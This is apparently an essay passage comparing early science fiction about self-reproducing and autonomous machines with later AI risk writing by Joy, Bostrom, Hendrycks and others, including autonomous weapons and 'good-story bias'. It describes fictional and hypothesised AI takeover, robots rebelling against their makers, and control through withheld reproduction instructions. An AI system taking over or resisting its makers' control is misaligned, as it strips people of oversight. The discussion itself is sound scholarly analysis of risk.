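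Some AI writers acknowledged debts to science fiction. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge cites Good, Drexler and Moravec in his 1993 essay on the technological singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than people make the future unpredictable. He also cites Poul Anderson's story "Kings Who Die", which is about connecting a brain to a computer, but not Anderson's "Epilogue", with its evolving rafts.

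### Autonomous weapons

Either writer is most likely to come up in debates about autonomous weapons, since both described weapons that need no soldiers. But neither appears in the best-known appeal, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in 2015 and thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed. The signers warned that an arms race would be almost inevitable if any major power pressed ahead with such weapons. They also expected the weapons to become cheap and common because they need no rare materials.

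The first warning resembles the soldiers' excuse in "Second Variety" that the Russians would have invented the claws anyway. The second resembles Lem's armies of cheap synthetic insects and Joy's contrast with nuclear weapons. But all these writers could learn from the nuclear arms race. Dick wrote his story in 1952, the year the United States first tested a hydrogen bomb, and Joy spends several pages on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the failure to stop that race. This common source is enough to explain the likeness, even if none of the later writers had read Dick.

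The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, comes closer to Lem. In it, swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down chosen victims, and nobody can say who sent them. Campaigners seldom mention Lem, likely because small drones already existed and showing a real one was more useful to them than citing his "Weapon Systems of the Twenty First Century", a review of an imaginary book. Translation can't be the reason, since the piece had been available in English for thirty years by then. The film's drones don't reproduce or evolve, so it leaves out what was most distinctive in both writers.

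### Which stories resemble the arguments

Taylor and Dorin sort the early stories about self-reproducing machines by what happens to people. In the largest group, intelligent machines take over. In a second group, machines change how humans evolve, for example by making life so easy that people grow weak, or by becoming part of human bodies. A third group is about society, and what people would do with their time if machines met all their needs.

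Classified by outcome, Joy's essay and Hendrycks's paper belong mostly with the takeover stories, and Bostrom's with those about human evolution. But this classification shows little about causes. It groups "Second Variety", in which hidden factories design the machines, with Butler's work, in which people breed them. By cause, Hendrycks's paper is much closer to Butler, who complains in *Erewhon* that the machines people breed for profit have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". A robot in Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933) finds the same arrangement funny: "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!"

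Few of these writers thought about controlling how the machines reproduce, and Taylor and Dorin find that Karel Čapek is the only early one who considers it seriously. In *R.U.R.* (1920), the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", rebellious robots besiege the factory that makes them. The people inside can bargain only with the secret formula for the robots' living material, without which the robots will die out. Merkle's broadcast architecture relies on the same idea, since his constructors can't copy themselves without instructions from outside. This too is only a resemblance, and an engineer could easily arrive at the idea alone.

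### Whether the fiction misleads

Some of the people most worried about AI think stories are a bad guide to it. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom described a "good-story bias", in which people overestimate the chance of events that make good plots because films and novels have made them familiar. Humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no successors, is an example of an event that would make a poor film. Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that people reason from *The Terminator* as if it were a historical case, even though a story is no evidence of what would really happen, because the novelist invents every event in it.

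Details make a story feel more likely, even when they add events that lower its probability. A story that requires five independent events, each with an 80 percent chance, has about a one in three chance of coming true. This problem also applies to risk research. Hendrycks introduces his argument with two invented stories, one hopeful and one not, but he uses them correctly by labeling both as hypothetical and then arguing for the steps separately. Taylor and Dorin add that the early stories may lean toward disaster partly because young white men wrote nearly all of them.

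The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because people who first meet a danger as entertainment may find it harder to take seriously when an engineer describes it. Joy had known stories about dangerous robots since childhood, but had always felt that sentient robots belonged to science fiction. He began to worry only when an inventor he respected told him they were coming, and afterward he wondered why the stories hadn't worried him sooner.

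Fiction probably misleads readers most about where to look for danger from AI. Readers of "Second Variety" learn to fear a machine disguised as a wounded soldier. Few novelists would write a scene about the decisive moment in Hendrycks's account, when an office manager renews the contract of whichever AI seems to have worked best.
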